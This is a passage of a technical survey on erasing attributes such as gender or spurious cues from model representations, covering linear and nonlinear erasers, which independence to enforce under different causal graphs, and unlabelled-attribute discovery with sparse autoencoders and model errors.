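A nonlinear predictor can still detect the attribute when the group means are equal. For example, if a coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability in one group and $+3$ or $-3$ with equal probability in the other, both means are zero and no linear predictor does better than a constant. But the square of the coordinate is always $1$ in the first group and $9$ in the second, so it identifies the group exactly.

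Even a linear score with a well-chosen threshold can predict the attribute from a guarded representation. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 in one group, and in the other is $-1$ with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1. Both means are again zero, so logistic regression learns a constant. But if the groups are equally common, the rule "below $-0.5$" identifies the group correctly 95% of the time. This is possible because the definition of guardedness covers only convex losses, and counting errors is not a convex loss. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, make a similar point about scores that rank examples. They also note that LEACE guarantees equal means only on the data used to fit it. On new data, the remaining squared difference between the means grows with the ratio of dimensions to fitting examples.

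Linear erasure can also be applied to nonlinear features computed from the representation. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects against classifiers that are linear in those features, but a classifier can still recover the attribute by applying another nonlinear function to them.

Obliviator, a method from Akbari and colleagues, minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) between the representation and the attribute. HSIC adds up squared covariances between many smooth functions of the two. With a suitable family of functions, it is zero only if the representation and attribute are independent. Obliviator alternates between training an encoder to lower the HSIC with the attribute, while keeping the encoder's output dependent on the task and the original representation, and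 searching for functions of that output that make task information easier to read without exposing the attribute. It works gradually because removing the attribute competes with preserving task information, and a single optimisation would probably reach a poor compromise.

The more cautious method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns a projection that matches the whole distributions of the attribute groups, rather than just their means. The paper warns that more flexible erasers can damage unrelated information.

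Some loss of information is unavoidable. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives a limit for representations with finitely many possible values, each of which reveals the attribute with certainty. If $r(x)$ is independent of $Z$, then

$$I(r(x); x) \le H(x \mid Z) = H(x) - H(Z),$$

where $I$ is the information that the erased representation retains about the original, and $H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a variable. Erasing a balanced two-valued attribute therefore costs at least one bit. An eraser reaches the limit if the erased representation and the attribute together determine the original, but not every dataset allows this.

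Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, turn that condition into a training objective. An encoder $e$ produces the erased representation, and a decoder $g$ receives this representation and the attribute label and tries to reconstruct the original. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\|x - g(e(x), Z)\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{HSIC}(e(x), Z).$$

The decoder gets the attribute for free, so the encoder has no need to store it. Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and exact independence together give an erased representation that retains as much information as possible. They tested the method on Bias in Bios by comparing profession accuracy at similar levels of gender leakage. The range for Obliviator covers versions with and without profession labels:

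| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

For BERT, 56% is roughly chance, so a nonlinear classifier recovered almost no information about gender. The autoencoder did this without profession labels and still beat the version of Obliviator that used them.

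The theorem does not strictly apply to this experiment, however, because it assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else in the representation, and professions in Bias in Bios are not independent of gender. In simulations, Simai and colleagues found that small violations of this assumption did only a little damage. The theorem also describes a perfectly trained model, while actual training only approaches its conditions. The evidence that gender was erased is that the tested classifiers and statistical tests did not detect it, but a different classifier might.

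Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can prevent all nonlinear classifiers from recovering an attribute without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. They argue that erasing an attribute is probably at least as hard as detecting it. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, which no feasible computation would detect.

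## Choosing which independence to enforce

Most of the erasers described so far are meant to remove an attribute $Z$ from a representation $R$ over the whole population. This is one of three possible targets. In the table, $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of" and a vertical bar means "given".

| Target | Meaning | Pursued by | Name in fairness research |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y \perp Z \mid R$ | Once we know $R$, $Z$ adds nothing about the label | IRM, in a weaker form, with the environment as $Z$ | Calibration |
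| $R \perp Z$ | $R$ has the same distribution for every value of $Z$ | Global erasure | Demographic parity |
| $R \perp Z \mid Y$ | $R$ has the same distribution for every value of $Z$ among examples with the same label | Conditional erasure | Equalized odds |

When the label and the attribute are associated, these targets conflict, and the right one depends on what caused the association.

### Three representations of the same images

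In the pooled Colored MNIST data, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour, which is $Z$ here, matches it 85% of the time. The table compares three one-bit representations. The second is the shape bit, reversed at random in 26% of the images where shape and colour agree. Each pair of probabilities lists the value for $Z = 0$ first, then $Z = 1$.

| $R$ | $P(R{=}1)$ | $P(R{=}1 \mid Y{=}1)$ | $P(Y{=}1 \mid R{=}1)$ | Target met | Matches label |
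|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.325, 0.675 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.346, 0.944 | $R \perp Z \mid Y$ | 75% |
| Altered shape | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.815, 0.556 | 0.244, 0.944 | $R \perp Z$ | 59% |
| Colour | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | –, 0.85 | $Y \perp Z \mid R$ | 85% |

Shape, the feature we want to keep, meets only the conditional target. Making it independent of colour lowers accuracy by 16 points. The target $Y \perp Z \mid R$ would let us keep colour, because once $R$ includes colour, $Z$ adds no information about $Y$. IRM avoids this problem because its $Z$ is the environment. Both labels are equally common in each environment of Colored MNIST, so shape meets all three targets with respect to the environment.

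The conflict is general. If $R$ is a single bit and $R \perp Z \mid Y$, then $P(R{=}1 \mid Z{=}1) - P(R{=}1 \mid Z{=}0)$ equals

$$\left[P(R{=}1 \mid Y{=}1) - P(R{=}1 \mid Y{=}0)\right]\left[P(Y{=}1 \mid Z{=}1) - P(Y{=}1 \mid Z{=}0)\right].$$

For shape, this is $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$. Nisarg Shah shows in lecture notes on fair classification that it can be zero only if $R$ carries no information about the label or the label is independent of the attribute. Suppose instead that $R \perp Z$ and $Y \perp Z \mid R$. Then $P(Y \mid Z)$ is the average of $P(Y \mid R)$ over a distribution of $R$ that is the same for every $Z$, so the label cannot depend on $Z$. The remaining pair of targets also conflicts, except in special cases such as a representation that determines the label perfectly.

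### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues start from what we want a predictor to do. Let $X(z)$ be the input we would have seen if the attribute had been $z$ and all else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z \text{ and } z'.$$

For example, the predicted sentiment of a film review should not change if we replace one actor's name with another. Ordinary data contain only one version of each review, so we cannot check this directly. But an invariant predictor uses only $X^\perp$, the part of the input that $Z$ does not affect, and the causal graph implies an independence for $X^\perp$ that we can test with ordinary data.

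To find which independence to enforce, we follow the path from $X^\perp$ to $Z$. A variable in the middle of a chain or a common cause transmits dependence unless we condition on it, while a collider, where two arrows meet, blocks dependence unless we condition on it. Using only selected examples means conditioning on the selection variable $S$.

| Situation | Path | Independence for an invariant predictor |
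|---|---|---|
| Label causes input, confounding | $X^\perp \leftarrow Y \leftarrow U \to Z$ | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| Label causes input, selection | $X^\perp \leftarrow Y \to S \leftarrow Z$ | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| Input causes label, confounding | $X^\perp \to Y \leftarrow U \to Z$ | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| Input causes label, selection on the label | $X^\perp \to Y \to S \leftarrow Z$ | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
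| Input causes label, selection on the input | $Y \leftarrow X^\perp \to S \leftarrow Z$ | $Y \perp Z \mid f(X)$ |
| Attribute biases the recorded label | $X^\perp \to Y \leftarrow Z$ | $f(X) \perp Z$ |

In the first two rows, a reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the text, and we predict the star rating from the text. Fans of romantic comedies may rate all films more generously than horror fans do, so genre and rating are associated. The path from text to genre runs through the rating, so holding the rating fixed blocks it.

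The third row fits predicting helpfulness votes, because readers vote after reading the text. The type of product affects both the votes and the reviewer's mood. The votes are therefore a collider, and conditioning on them would create a dependence between the quality of the writing and its tone. If a badly written review has many votes, the type of product is probably the reason, and that type also makes a cheerful tone more likely.

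Selection on the label makes the conditional target correct again. Veitch and colleagues prove this for purely spurious associations, meaning that the rest of the input adds no information about the label given $X^\perp$ and $Z$.

The last two rows come from *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023). In the first, a bank may have repayment data only for people who chose that bank, and their choice may depend on their finances and on a protected attribute such as race. Calibration is then the right target, provided that $f$ keeps all the information $X^\perp$ contains about repayment. In the last row, race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether someone commits one.

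If the label generates the attribute, as with colour in Colored MNIST, the label is again in the middle of the path, so the conditional target applies. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single independence is valid for all of these mechanisms. Any method that always enforces the same one will therefore fail on some datasets.

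### What happens with the wrong target

Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with a penalty on the distance between its prediction distributions for different values of $Z$. The marginal version compares all examples, and the conditional version compares examples with the same label. In one test they altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews according to a random attribute associated with the review score. The score causes the text here, so the conditional penalty is the right one. When they switched the attribute in each review, the predicted label changed in 1.4% of cases for the best model with the conditional penalty and 2.8% for the best model with the marginal penalty. Marginal penalties strong enough to help also reduced accuracy.

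With real sentiment as the attribute, the mismatch did more harm. When the task was to predict whether a product had the tag "Clothing", which affects the text of its reviews, the marginal penalty made the classifier more sensitive to swapped positive and negative adjectives than using no penalty did. The marginal penalty was the right one for predicting helpfulness votes, which the text affects, and it gave the best accuracy when the association between sentiment and votes changed. Without a penalty, the helpfulness classifier scored below chance once the association had reversed strongly enough.

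Kaur and colleagues' method, CACM, takes the type of each attribute as an input and enforces the matching independence. On digits with a shifting colour cue, it reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 50.0% for IRM and 30.9% for ERM. When both colour and rotation shifted, accuracy was 54.1% for CACM, 39.6% for IRM and 25.2% for ERM. CACM also uses attribute labels, which IRM does not need, so enforcing the matching independence may account for only part of its lead.

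### An independence does not guarantee invariance

A counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy the matching independence, but a predictor that satisfies it may still depend on the attribute. Fawkes and Evans (2023) give an extreme case in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*. Let $Z$ be a coin flip, and let the output be $Z$ if a second coin shows heads and $1 - Z$ if it shows tails. The output is independent of $Z$, yet changing $Z$ always changes the output. They prove that no set of independences gives any lower limit on how often a prediction would stay the same if the attribute changed.

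Anthis and Veitch claim that a predictor is counterfactually invariant if and only if it satisfies the independence for its graph. They assume faithfulness, which means that no causal effects cancel exactly, and this rules out the two coins. The usual defence is that exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but this is weaker for a trained predictor, because a penalty on dependence rewards any solution in which the effects cancel.

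Their experiment avoids the problem by building in the invariance. They added a simulated protected attribute to census data on income, biased the data in three ways, and averaged an ordinary classifier's predictions over both values of the attribute. In each case, the fairness measure for the matching graph differed between the groups by at most 0.004, while the other two measures differed by 0.08 to 0.82. When the attribute had biased the labels, the averaged predictor scored 82.0% on unbiased data, compared with 80.3% for the ordinary one. It gained about one point under selection on the label and nothing under selection on the input.

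### Erasing an attribute within each label

He and colleagues study the conflict for linear erasure. Let $x$ be the representation and let $Y$ and $Z$ take the values 0 and 1. Write $q = P(Y{=}1)$, and for each label $y$ let $\mu_y$ be the mean of $x$, $\rho_y$ the share of examples with $Z = 1$, and $c_y$ the covariance of $x$ with $Z$ among the examples with that label. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, Z) = \underbrace{(1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1}_{\text{within labels}} + \underbrace{q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)}_{\text{through the label}}.$$

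Global linear guardedness means the left side is zero, and guardedness within each label means $c_0$ and $c_1$ are zero. If both hold, then $(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0) = 0$, so either the label and the attribute are unassociated or the two classes have the same mean, which leaves no linear task signal. SPLINCE (called SPLICE above) keeps the covariance with the task label, so whenever the label and the attribute are associated, it must leave some linear information about the attribute within at least one label.

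Stronger erasure does not resolve the conflict. He and colleagues prove that when the label $Y$ and attribute $Z$ are associated, any $R$ that is exactly independent of $Z$ but informative about $Y$ must depend on $Z$ given $Y$. This dependence can also occur when $Y$ and $Z$ are not associated. For example, if $Y$ and $Z$ are independent fair coin flips and $R$ records whether they differ, $R$ is independent of $Z$, but $R$ and $Y$ together determine $Z$.

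Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), deletes only the directions $c_0$ and $c_1$. It makes the smallest mean squared change that sets both within-label covariances to zero. Fitting it requires examples annotated with both labels, but applying it requires neither label because the fitted map is the same for every example.

Suppose that $x_1$ is $Z$ plus noise and $x_2$ is $Y$ plus independent noise, that both values of each variable are equally common, and that $Y$ and $Z$ agree 80% of the time. The decomposition is

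$$(0.25,\ 0.15) = (0.16,\ 0) + (0.09,\ 0.15).$$

LEACE deletes the direction on the left, which leaves only $x_2 - 0.6x_1$. This coordinate has mean 0.2 in both attribute groups, but among examples with the same label its mean is 0.6 lower when $Z = 1$. TC-LEACE deletes $(1, 0)$ and leaves $x_2$, whose mean depends only on the label. Over the whole population, a linear probe on $x_2$ can still predict the attribute, but only because the label is correlated with it. If that correlation later changes, a classifier that uses $x_2$ keeps its accuracy within each label.

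### Chest tubes in radiographs

He and colleagues tested both erasers on 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the attribute was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. Of the images, 3,196 showed pneumothorax, 1,423 showed a tube, and 1,253 showed both. Pneumothorax was therefore present in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without. Classifiers are known to use tubes as a shortcut for the diagnosis. The disease leads to the treatment, so $Y \to Z$ and the conditional target is the appropriate one.

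The representations came from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest radiographs. The researchers kept all of a patient's images on the same side of each train-test split. They trained the attackers, classifiers that try to detect the tube, on patients the eraser had not seen. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

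| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

TC-LEACE avoided 76% of LEACE's loss on the linear task, and the tube was about as hard to detect within each diagnosis as with LEACE. LEACE also reversed the shortcut. The linear classifier detected treated cases of pneumothorax more easily than untreated ones before erasure, but much less easily after LEACE. With TC-LEACE, treated cases were again slightly easier to detect.

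An audit over all images would wrongly rank TC-LEACE as leaking more than LEACE. The diagnosis alone predicts tubes with an AUROC of 0.886. LEACE's representations score lower, at 0.804, but they still reveal the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

Neither eraser stops a nonlinear attacker. TC-LEACE also has little data for one of its two directions, because only 170 images show a tube but no pneumothorax. Among images without pneumothorax, the linear attacker scored 0.651 after TC-LEACE and 0.608 after LEACE. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same images they released, the scores fell to 0.502 and 0.564. This suggests that the guarantee holds on the images used for fitting, and that estimation error causes most of the remaining leakage.

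### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

To vary the strength of the association, He and colleagues used CelebA, whose photographs have labels for 40 attributes. They chose 100 pairs of task and attribute in advance and kept the 85 that had at least 100 test images for every combination of the two labels. The task label's frequency differed between the attribute groups by 0 to 68 percentage points, and the difference was largest for smiling and high cheekbones. They repeated the experiment with four general-purpose image models.

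After LEACE, a linear probe on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5 every time, as the theory requires. On new people, attackers given the task label still detected the attribute within labels, with an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900 depending on the image model. Most of the remaining information was nonlinear. With CLIP, one of the image models, a linear attacker averaged 0.579 overall and 0.619 on the third of pairs with the strongest associations.

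On average, LEACE reduced performance on the linear task only slightly. More than three quarters of this loss came from comparisons between images with different attribute values, which He et al. focus on. For the most strongly associated third of pairs, this part of the loss was 0.031 to 0.039, and TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of it. For the least associated third, TC-LEACE did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence for TC-LEACE therefore comes from strongly associated pairs, and mainly from the radiographs. He et al. designed these tests for privacy and did not measure accuracy after the association had changed.

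### When the attribute is latent

Conditional erasure needs the task label and an estimate of the attribute for each training example. If only environment labels are available, one can enforce independence from the environment instead. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) gives the example of a model that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic damage in 11 Thai clinics. Lighting, worn cameras and eye drops affected the photographs, and nobody had listed these factors in advance.

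Their theory assumes a hidden confounder $U$ that associates the label with the latent attribute, and environments $E$ that differ only in how common each value of $U$ is. A representation $R$ that the latent attribute does not affect must then satisfy one of three conditions:

- $R \perp E \mid Y$ if the label causes the input, as in the retina photographs.
- $R \perp E$ if the input causes the label and $U$ affects the label directly.
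- $Y \perp E \mid R$ if the input causes the label and $U$ affects the label only through $X^\perp$. This is the case that suits IRM.

The two-bit version of Colored MNIST illustrates the difference. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, and colour 80% to 95% of the time in the four training environments but 10% at test. The classes are now imbalanced, and their proportions vary between environments. If the label generates the shape, IRM keeps using colour, and its learned outputs imply a test accuracy of 42.5%. Weighting the examples so that both classes count equally in every environment restores the shape rule and its 75% accuracy.

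If the shape generates the label instead, plain IRM finds the shape rule, but IRM with the same weighting does not. After weighting, shape agrees with the label 61% of the time in two environments and 72% in the other two, so it no longer looks stable, and the method outputs zero for every image. Many practitioners balance classes routinely, without treating it as a causal assumption.

Sometimes the data can identify the mechanism. Kaur and colleagues give a sequence of tests that apply when every attribute is observed, all those associated with the label are of the same type, and the environment is unrelated to the causes of the label. If $Y \perp E \mid Z$, the association comes from selection. If that independence fails but $X \perp E \mid Z, Y$ holds, the label generates the attribute. If both fail, there is a confounder. These tests use the attribute, so when it is latent they would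 have to rely on an estimate of it.

If the environment is related to the causes of the label, the tests fail, and Kaur and colleagues conclude that someone has to supply the mechanism. The independence to enforce may also need to change, since only independences that also condition on the environment remain valid. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) analyses a graph in which environments contain different objects even within a class, so the true causal features satisfy neither $R \perp E$ nor $R \perp E \mid Y$.

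An accurate estimate of a latent attribute is not enough to choose what to erase. In the review examples, the sentiment score is the same for both tasks, but sentiment should be erased globally when predicting helpfulness votes and conditionally when predicting the product's category. The choice depends on how people wrote, labelled and selected the examples, and a model's activations may not contain that information.

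Conditional erasure also needs the confounding attribute to vary among examples with the same label. In the insecure-code dataset, every example combines the task with the malicious persona, so the covariance between the representation and the persona is zero whatever the representation contains, and TC-LEACE would delete nothing. The version that presents the same code as teaching material provides the needed variation, because it keeps the task and changes the persona.

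## Finding an unlabelled attribute in a model's activations

Erasing an attribute requires at least an estimate of it for each training example. If nobody has labelled the attribute, the model's errors may help to estimate it. A classifier that recognises waterbirds by the water behind them will make most of its errors on waterbirds over land and landbirds over water, so those errors provide information about the background.

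### Contrasting a model's errors

EIIL and XRM use errors to divide the examples into groups. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry and colleagues instead use errors to find directions in the representation, which one can then delete. Their method needs a frozen image classifier and an audit set of held-out images with class labels but no attribute labels.

For each class, they collect the images that the model assigns to it, cut these into patches, and record the activations at a layer where activations are never negative. They then approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few concept vectors:

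$$a \approx u_1 w_1 + u_2 w_2 + \cdots + u_r w_r, \qquad u_k \ge 0.$$

The concept vectors have no negative entries either. The terms therefore cannot cancel, and each vector tends to match something recognisable, such as vegetation.

For the class "waterbird", a false negative is a waterbird that the model calls a landbird, and a false positive is a landbird that it calls a waterbird. For each error, Vitry and colleagues change the activations, not the weights, by taking a step that lowers the loss:

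$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L(a, y).$$

Let $n_k$ and $p_k$ be the shares of false negatives and false positives in which concept $k$ is present ($u_k > 0$), and let $n'_k$ and $p'_k$ be the shares after the step. The bias score of the concept is

$$S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(n'_k - n_k) + (p_k - p'_k)\right].$$

If the step increases the share of false negatives with water from 10% to 80% and reduces the share of false positives with water from 90% to 30%, water scores 0.65. The reasoning is that a false negative contains a waterbird, so the bird's features should already be present and the missing evidence is probably the water. A false positive contains no waterbird, so water probably caused the mistake.

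On Waterbirds, concepts that scored above 0.55 were reliably about the background, which filled more than 80% of their most typical patches on average. An automatic labeller described one of them with words such as "bamboo" and another with "wave" and "sea". The flagged concepts' statistically significant correlations with the true background label averaged 0.39, compared with 0.15 for the other concepts. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious attribute was gender, the averages were only 0.16 and 0.12.

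Vitry and colleagues then removed the flagged concepts from the activations without retraining the model. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of class and attribute:

| Dataset | Before | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Coloured digits | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

The gains on the photographs are useful for a method that uses no attribute labels, but GroupDRO, which retrains the model with group labels, has reached 91.4% on Waterbirds (with a larger network) and 88.9% on CelebA. On the digits, removal made the results worse, possibly because the concept vectors mixed colour with shape.

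The threshold of 0.55 also gives false alarms. In digit classifiers trained without any colour bias, it flagged one or two concepts on average, and removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%, depending on the audit set. On CelebA, one commonly flagged concept for the class "blond" consisted of patches of blond hair, the feature the classifier is supposed to use. Vitry and colleagues suggest that this concept represents the length and shape of the hair. That is plausible, but the score cannot distinguish this from the concept representing hair colour.

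Lin and colleagues' mirror-image argument also applies here. Suppose a model follows colour on the pooled Colored MNIST data. In its errors, colour never matches the label and shape matches it 75% of the time, so the correcting step adds or removes colour, and colour gets the high score. The errors are the same in the mirror-image dataset, so the method would flag colour there too, even though colour is the invariant feature in that dataset. An audit set with a different correlation could supply the missing information, because it would be a second environment, but the audit sets for Waterbirds and CelebA had the same correlation as the training data.

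### Switching off features that a person judges irrelevant

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$x = b + f_1(x)\,v_1 + \cdots + f_m(x)\,v_m + \epsilon(x).$$

The $v_i$ are the feature directions, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Training penalises both this error and the strengths, so most strengths are zero for any given input. It uses ordinary unlabelled text and relies on the sparsity assumption described earlier.

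A person can find out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is most active. Subtracting $f_i(x)\,v_i$ from the activations switches the feature off. Unlike linear erasure, this changes the activations only for inputs on which the feature is active.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to remove gender from a profession classifier without gender labels. They trained the classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses from Bias in Bios. Gender never varies within a profession in this set, so conditional erasure would delete nothing, as in the insecure-code data. An error-based method would also have few errors to use, since a classifier can fit these examples by gender alone.

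Their procedure, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were zero. They used gradients to avoid a separate run for every feature, and 67 features mattered.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features. Marks and colleagues judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated words in women's biographies.
3. Switch off the irrelevant features.
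4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biographies.

The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so the predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
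| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. This was possible because it used information from outside the training set. The autoencoders were trained on general text, in which gender and profession vary separately, and the person knew the task was to recognise professions. But Marks and colleagues had introduced the gender correlation deliberately, so the experiment does not show whether a person would recognise an attribute that nobody suspected. It also covered only one pair of professions and one 70-million-parameter model.

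### SHIFT as a benchmark

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic score for autoencoders:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{before}}}.$$

The score is the accuracy gained by switching features off, divided by the accuracy gained by training on balanced data. The original experiment, without retraining, would score $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) = 0.86$.

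A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, replaced the person. Its agreement with human ratings was 0.44 for features related to gender and 0.58 for those related to profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Karvonen and colleagues had adjusted the model's instructions using the same 60 examples on which they measured agreement, so agreement might be lower on new features.

They also proposed a faster version that selects features using a probe, trained on labels of the spurious attribute, instead of a judge. This version entered the standard benchmark suite as "spurious correlation removal", and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* still used it in November 2026. The benchmark measures how well an autoencoder isolates a known attribute, so it doesn't test whether the autoencoder can help find an unlabelled one.

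Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured this score for a widely used autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2b, a language model with about two billion parameters. Switching off ten features gave a score of 0.17, and switching off 500 gave 0.35. Both are far below 0.86, but they come from a single layer of a much larger model, while Marks and colleagues edited features in many places.

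The score may also be misleading. Karvonen and colleagues had found that it rose on average as autoencoders trained. In Chanin's runs, it fell during training when 500 features were switched off, and for two of four autoencoders it fell even when only ten were. Chanin also tested the score on artificial activations built from known features. An autoencoder with exactly the right features scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 features switched off, autoencoders that had recovered the true directions better tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.64).

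Chanin recommends against using the score to compare autoencoders. The audit does not undermine the SHIFT experiment, which measured the classifier's accuracy directly, but it leaves little evidence about which autoencoders work best for this purpose.

An autoencoder feature may also closely match the right direction but never activate when the true feature is present, so switching it off would change nothing. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, compared autoencoder features with known directions and found this inactivity in 9% of close matches in a well-trained autoencoder and up to 77% in a degraded one.

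### Concepts that separate a model's behaviours

Autoencoders produce thousands of features, most of them irrelevant to a given decision. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) look only for concepts that change a model's behaviour. Their method takes the model's activations $g(x)$ and a behaviour class $c$ for each prompt, and outputs a short vector $z = \tau(g(x))$ with one coordinate per concept.

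In the main example, a language model reads a biography and answers whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually says yes for high-income occupations and no for low-income ones. For medium-income occupations, it says yes more often for men. This gives four behaviour classes, and clustering the probability of "yes" can identify them without gender or occupation labels.

The method rests on two assumptions:

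- The log-odds between behaviour classes are linear in the concepts.
- Every concept separates some pair of classes on its own. For some examples, changing that concept alone moves the model from one class to the other, and changing any other single concept does not.

Training combines two losses. The first trains $z$ to predict the behaviour class. The second uses examples sampled from each pair of classes and is low when two of them have $z$ vectors that differ in only one coordinate. Goyal and colleagues prove that the concepts are then identifiable up to order and scale.

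They tested this on real biographies but simulated the behaviour classes from gender and occupation level, so that they knew the true concepts. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the learned coordinates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true concepts. A baseline that replaced the second loss with an input reconstruction loss gave 0.54, and the two most predictive features of a sparse autoencoder gave 0.51.

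In a second experiment, they used the same model's real refusals and found one coordinate that they interpreted as harmfulness and another as topic. There are no ground-truth concepts to check that interpretation against.

The method would not have solved the SHIFT problem. Two classes form only one pair, so the second assumption allows only one concept, and a classifier trained on male professors and female nurses would yield a mixture of gender and profession.

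The method finds attributes that are "causal" in the sense that they affect the model's answer. Gender and occupation both do, so the method returns both, and someone still has to decide which of them should not affect it.

### Adjusting for the confounders in a text

An alternative to deleting an attribute, used in causal inference, is to compare examples that have similar values of it. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, do this with a language model's internal representation. In their example, they ask whether mentioning military service in a candidate's biography raises voters' ratings. Biographies that mention it also differ from the others in education, family and length, and nobody has a complete list of these differences.

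An open language model writes each biography or reproduces an existing one word for word. The researchers record the model's internal representation $R$, whether the biography mentions military service ($T$), and how a voter rated it ($Y$). The model generates text without randomness, so $R$ determines the text and contains every confounding feature in it.

Comparing biographies with the same $R$ is impossible, because $R$ also determines $T$. All biographies with a given $R$ mention military service, or none do. Imai and Nakamura therefore compress $R$ into a shorter summary $f(R)$, which they call a deconfounder, by minimising

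$$\sum_i \left(Y_i - \mu_{T_i}(f(R_i))\right)^2.$$

The functions $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ use the same summary, $f(R)$, to predict the rating with and without military service, respectively. The average of $\mu_1(f(R)) - \mu_0(f(R))$ estimates the effect, and a further correction uses the probability of $T$ given $f(R)$.

Training $f$ to also predict $T$, as a popular earlier method does, would bring back the original problem. If the probability of $T$ given $f(R)$ is close to 0 or 1 for many texts, the summary $f(R)$ has probably kept too much information about $T$.

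The central assumption, separability, is that one could add or remove military service without changing the confounding features. The guarantee also applies to the full representation, but Imai and Nakamura usually keep only the last token's activations, an approximation they tested in simulations.

Wang and Blei also used the word "deconfounder", but for a method that infers an unobserved confounder from correlations among causes. Imai and Nakamura assume that the confounders are visible in the text but have not been listed.

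*Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (Imai and Nakamura, 2025) applies the method to 75,324 posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, to study what users do after the government censors one of their posts. The content of the post is a confounder because it affects both the censorship and the user's later behaviour. Imai and Nakamura found that censored users posted less afterwards and faced much more censorship. The original study, which matched posts by topic, had found no clear drop in posting.

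To check for remaining confounding, they added the share of censorship-related keywords to each analysis. If the method had already adjusted for content, this should barely change the estimates. In the full sample, the estimates changed by 0.7% to 8.4%. In the small matched sample of 879 posts, they changed by 20% to 28%, compared with 20% to 535% for topic matching, but the margins of error in that sample are too large for a firm comparison.

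Ordinary Qwen3 embeddings gave results similar to those from the internal representation, but Sentence-BERT embeddings reversed the sign of the effect on later censorship.

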